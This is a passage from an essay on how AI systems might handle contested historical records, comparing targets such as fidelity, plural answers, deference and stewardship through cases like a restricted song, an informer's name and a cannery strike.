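Researchers could test an AI system by planting restricted records and known errors in a collection, then counting how many of the system's claims the cited sources support, how many of the gaps it reports, and how many accepted corrections still hold a month later. Training can teach a model to report a restriction it finds attached to a record, but not what a filter removed before training, so the developer has to keep a log of what was removed. Corrections need staff who read complaints and have the power to act on them.

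*Whose Knowledge Counts?* describes a browser extension designed by researchers and educators in Hawaiʻi. A teacher could use it to look up sources related to a chatbot's answer and flag a doubtful passage for review by a more experienced community member. The flagged passages would stay on local computers and be shared only with people the community trusts. This would help Hawaiian teachers, but it wouldn't correct the chatbot for anyone else unless the chatbot's developer agreed to use their work.

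The best argument for stewardship is that it makes other mistakes easier to find, including mistakes about who should have authority over the historical record. A historian who sees that a government closed a file can challenge the closure without first settling who should have that authority.

Citations can also make a bad answer look trustworthy. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examined the inside of a small Llama model and found that whether it added a citation depended heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names. A model like this might cite a document about the foreman's retirement party for a claim about the beating, because both name him. Research reviewed in *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that people trust an answer more when it has more citations, whether or not the citations support it.

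Stewardship also doesn't determine what a system should withhold, because a censor could publish reasons, cite sources and answer every complaint politely while still hiding a massacre.

### Four cases

The table shows what a system would probably do if its developer trained it for only one target. "Plural answers" here means the Overton form.

| Target | Who invented the radio, asked in English and Russian | Unexcavated site on Indigenous land | Named informer in a police file | Oral history scraped against its donor's terms |
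|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | States what Marconi and Popov each did, with the same facts in both languages | Gives the coordinates if the evidence is good | Gives the name if the file is reliable | Quotes the interview accurately |
| Plural answers | Names both men and any other serious claimant in both languages | Gives different views of what the site was, but has no rule on coordinates | Gives different accounts of what the informer did, but has no rule on the name | Includes the donor's account among others |
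| Deference | Has no rule, because nobody has authority over the question | Withholds the coordinates unless the community agrees | Leaves the name to the archive, which can check who is asking | Doesn't use the interview |
| User's choice | Makes the case for either man on request | Gives the coordinates to anyone who asks | Gives the name to anyone who asks | Uses the interview if the user wants it |
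| Stewardship | Cites sources for each man's claim | Gives or withholds the coordinates, but states which and why | Gives or withholds the name, but states which and why | Discloses the donor's terms and lets the archive ask for removal |
| **Do they agree?** | **Yes: an answer naming both men can meet all five** | **No: deference requires closure, while fidelity and user's choice favour disclosure** | **No, for the same reason** | **No, for the same reason** |

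The radio case is a good reason not to use the distributional form for questions about who deserves credit. If the population to match is the speakers of the question's language, a model should credit Popov more often when asked in Russian, and the gap that Guey and colleagues measured would count partly as a success.

In the other three cases, people disagree mostly about access, not about what is true. When asked about the site, the system should give a rough region and say that it is withholding the rest. If the informer was a private person, the system should send the user to the archive. The public has a much stronger claim to the name if the informer later became a minister and the evidence is good.

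The scraped interview is a harder case because the system may have no record of how it got the text. Interviewers can avoid the problem by keeping sensitive subjects off the recording. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) describes a project, reviewed with help from Google's legal team, in which researchers prepared prompts on general topics. They did so because an earlier project using unstructured conversation had recorded stories of dispossession, trauma and suicide. This makes sense for training a speech recogniser, but an oral historian who did the same would lose much of what later generations most need to know.

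### Checking who has authority

A system can't rely on a Label's icon alone, because anyone can copy it onto a web page. But Local Contexts gives each customised Label a permanent identifier that software can read, so a system could check whether the Label is registered. That still wouldn't prove that the people who registered it speak for everyone in the record. The system would also have to distinguish Labels from Notices, which can serve as placeholders, according to DataCite's *Local Contexts Notices and Labels*. If it finds a Notice, it should still look for the community's decision.

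Other signals are no easier to interpret. Keller's *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* (2026) surveyed the machine-readable ways to opt out of AI training at the end of 2025 and found no single mechanism or settled vocabulary.

A system that can't verify a claim still has to do something while it waits for a person to check. One rule is to withhold the record for now if

$$pH > (1-p)L$$

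Here $p$ is the chance that the claim is genuine, $H$ is the harm of showing a record that should be closed, and $L$ is the harm of hiding one that should be open. Suppose $p$ is 0.3. For an unexcavated site, $H$ might be 20 and $L$ might be 1. The expected harm is then 6 from showing the coordinates and 0.7 from hiding them, so the system withholds them. For a report on the foreman's violence that the cannery's owners want closed, $H$ might be 1 and $L$ might be 5. The expected harm is then 0.3 from showing the report and 3.5 from hiding it, so the system shows it. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the inequality shows why equally doubtful claims should close some records and not others.

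People may make false claims to gain access to restricted material or to have material withheld. A chatbot should never accept a typed statement such as "I am an elder of this clan" as proof that someone may hear a restricted song, because sharing the song can't be undone. A false request to withhold material does less damage if the closure ends quickly. A thousand such requests could still keep a subject hidden for months, so temporary closures need a deadline and somebody to review them.

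Conflicts between genuine authorities are harder to resolve, because checking identities doesn't help. The educators in Hawaiʻi thought the community should have control but had no clear consensus on how it should govern. When a clan's elders disagree about the mourning song, the system should keep it closed until they settle the matter. It shouldn't apply that rule to evidence of abuse, because the people accused could then keep the evidence closed by continuing to disagree.

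Dominant groups can exploit deference more easily than anyone else, because they control the offices that look official to an AI system. A ministry can claim authority over a minority's testimony because the minority lives in its territory. A council can claim the same authority over the testimony of a member who accuses it. To prevent this, nobody should have the final say over evidence of how they treated people under their power. Developers could test for this with pairs of nearly identical requests. In one, survivors ask a system to keep their testimony private. In the other, the government they accuse asks for the same testimony to be closed. A system that complies with both has learned to defer to official requesters even when they are the accused.

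### Different authorities for facts, access and interpretation

Layered rules assign each kind of question to a different authority, and stewardship applies to all of them. Evidence settles questions about what happened, and no owner, community or state can overrule it. The people whom disclosure could harm, or a custodian acting for them, decide who gets access, subject to outside review. Nobody has the final say on interpretation, so the system gives the main reasonable accounts and lets users ask for one in more depth.

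To answer a question about the cannery strike, a system would first check access and find that nine minutes of the interview are closed until 2045. It would then state what the open evidence supports, including the beating, whatever the owners prefer. Next it would say that some people remember the strike as a dispute over pay and others as a protest against unsafe machines. Finally, it would cite the interview and mention the closed minutes. This requires changing the fidelity target so that scorers don't penalise a gap that the answer openly marks.

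The layers aren't fully separate. Whoever controls access to records can control which facts are established by closing the evidence, as Britain did with its colonial files. A system can reduce the damage by giving less certain answers when relevant records are known to be closed, especially if the people accused of wrongdoing closed them, but it can't allow for files whose existence nobody has admitted.

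Someone must also decide whether a question is one of fact or interpretation. Whether soldiers killed civilians in a village is a question of fact, but whether the killings were genocide depends on both evidence of intent and a legal definition. A government that can't deny the deaths may insist that "genocide" is mere interpretation, and a model that adopts this classification will present a well-supported finding of genocide as one opinion among several. Developers should publish how they classify such questions and let historians challenge those classifications, although this will only make the dispute public, not settle it.

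The scheme may also seem foreign to the communities it is meant to protect. For the singer's clan, the right to perform the song, its meaning and the truth of what it tells may be inseparable. A system that files them under three headings reflects an archivist's way of thinking. The clan can still restrict access to the song, which protects the clan from the worst consequences, but it can't make outsiders accept the song's account of the past without question.

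A more general objection is that no single system can be fair to everyone. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) refers to its authors' argument that one system cannot be fairly aligned with many parties. It also points out that choosing alignment targets democratically runs into problems like the one in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved in 1951 that when voters rank three or more options, no method of combining their rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions without making one voter a dictator.

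Layers reduce this problem, because the clan and the cannery's owners no longer have to agree on one ranking of everything. But when a single sentence is both evidence of a crime and a private confession, somebody still has to decide which takes priority, and the losing side may reasonably call the result unfair.

The alternative is to let each party decide what its own system is trained to do. The cannery's owners, the union and the county archive could each run an assistant, and readers could compare them. This works fairly well for interpretation, as it does with books, but it fails for access, because once one system publishes the coordinates of a burial ground, the others can't protect the site by withholding them.
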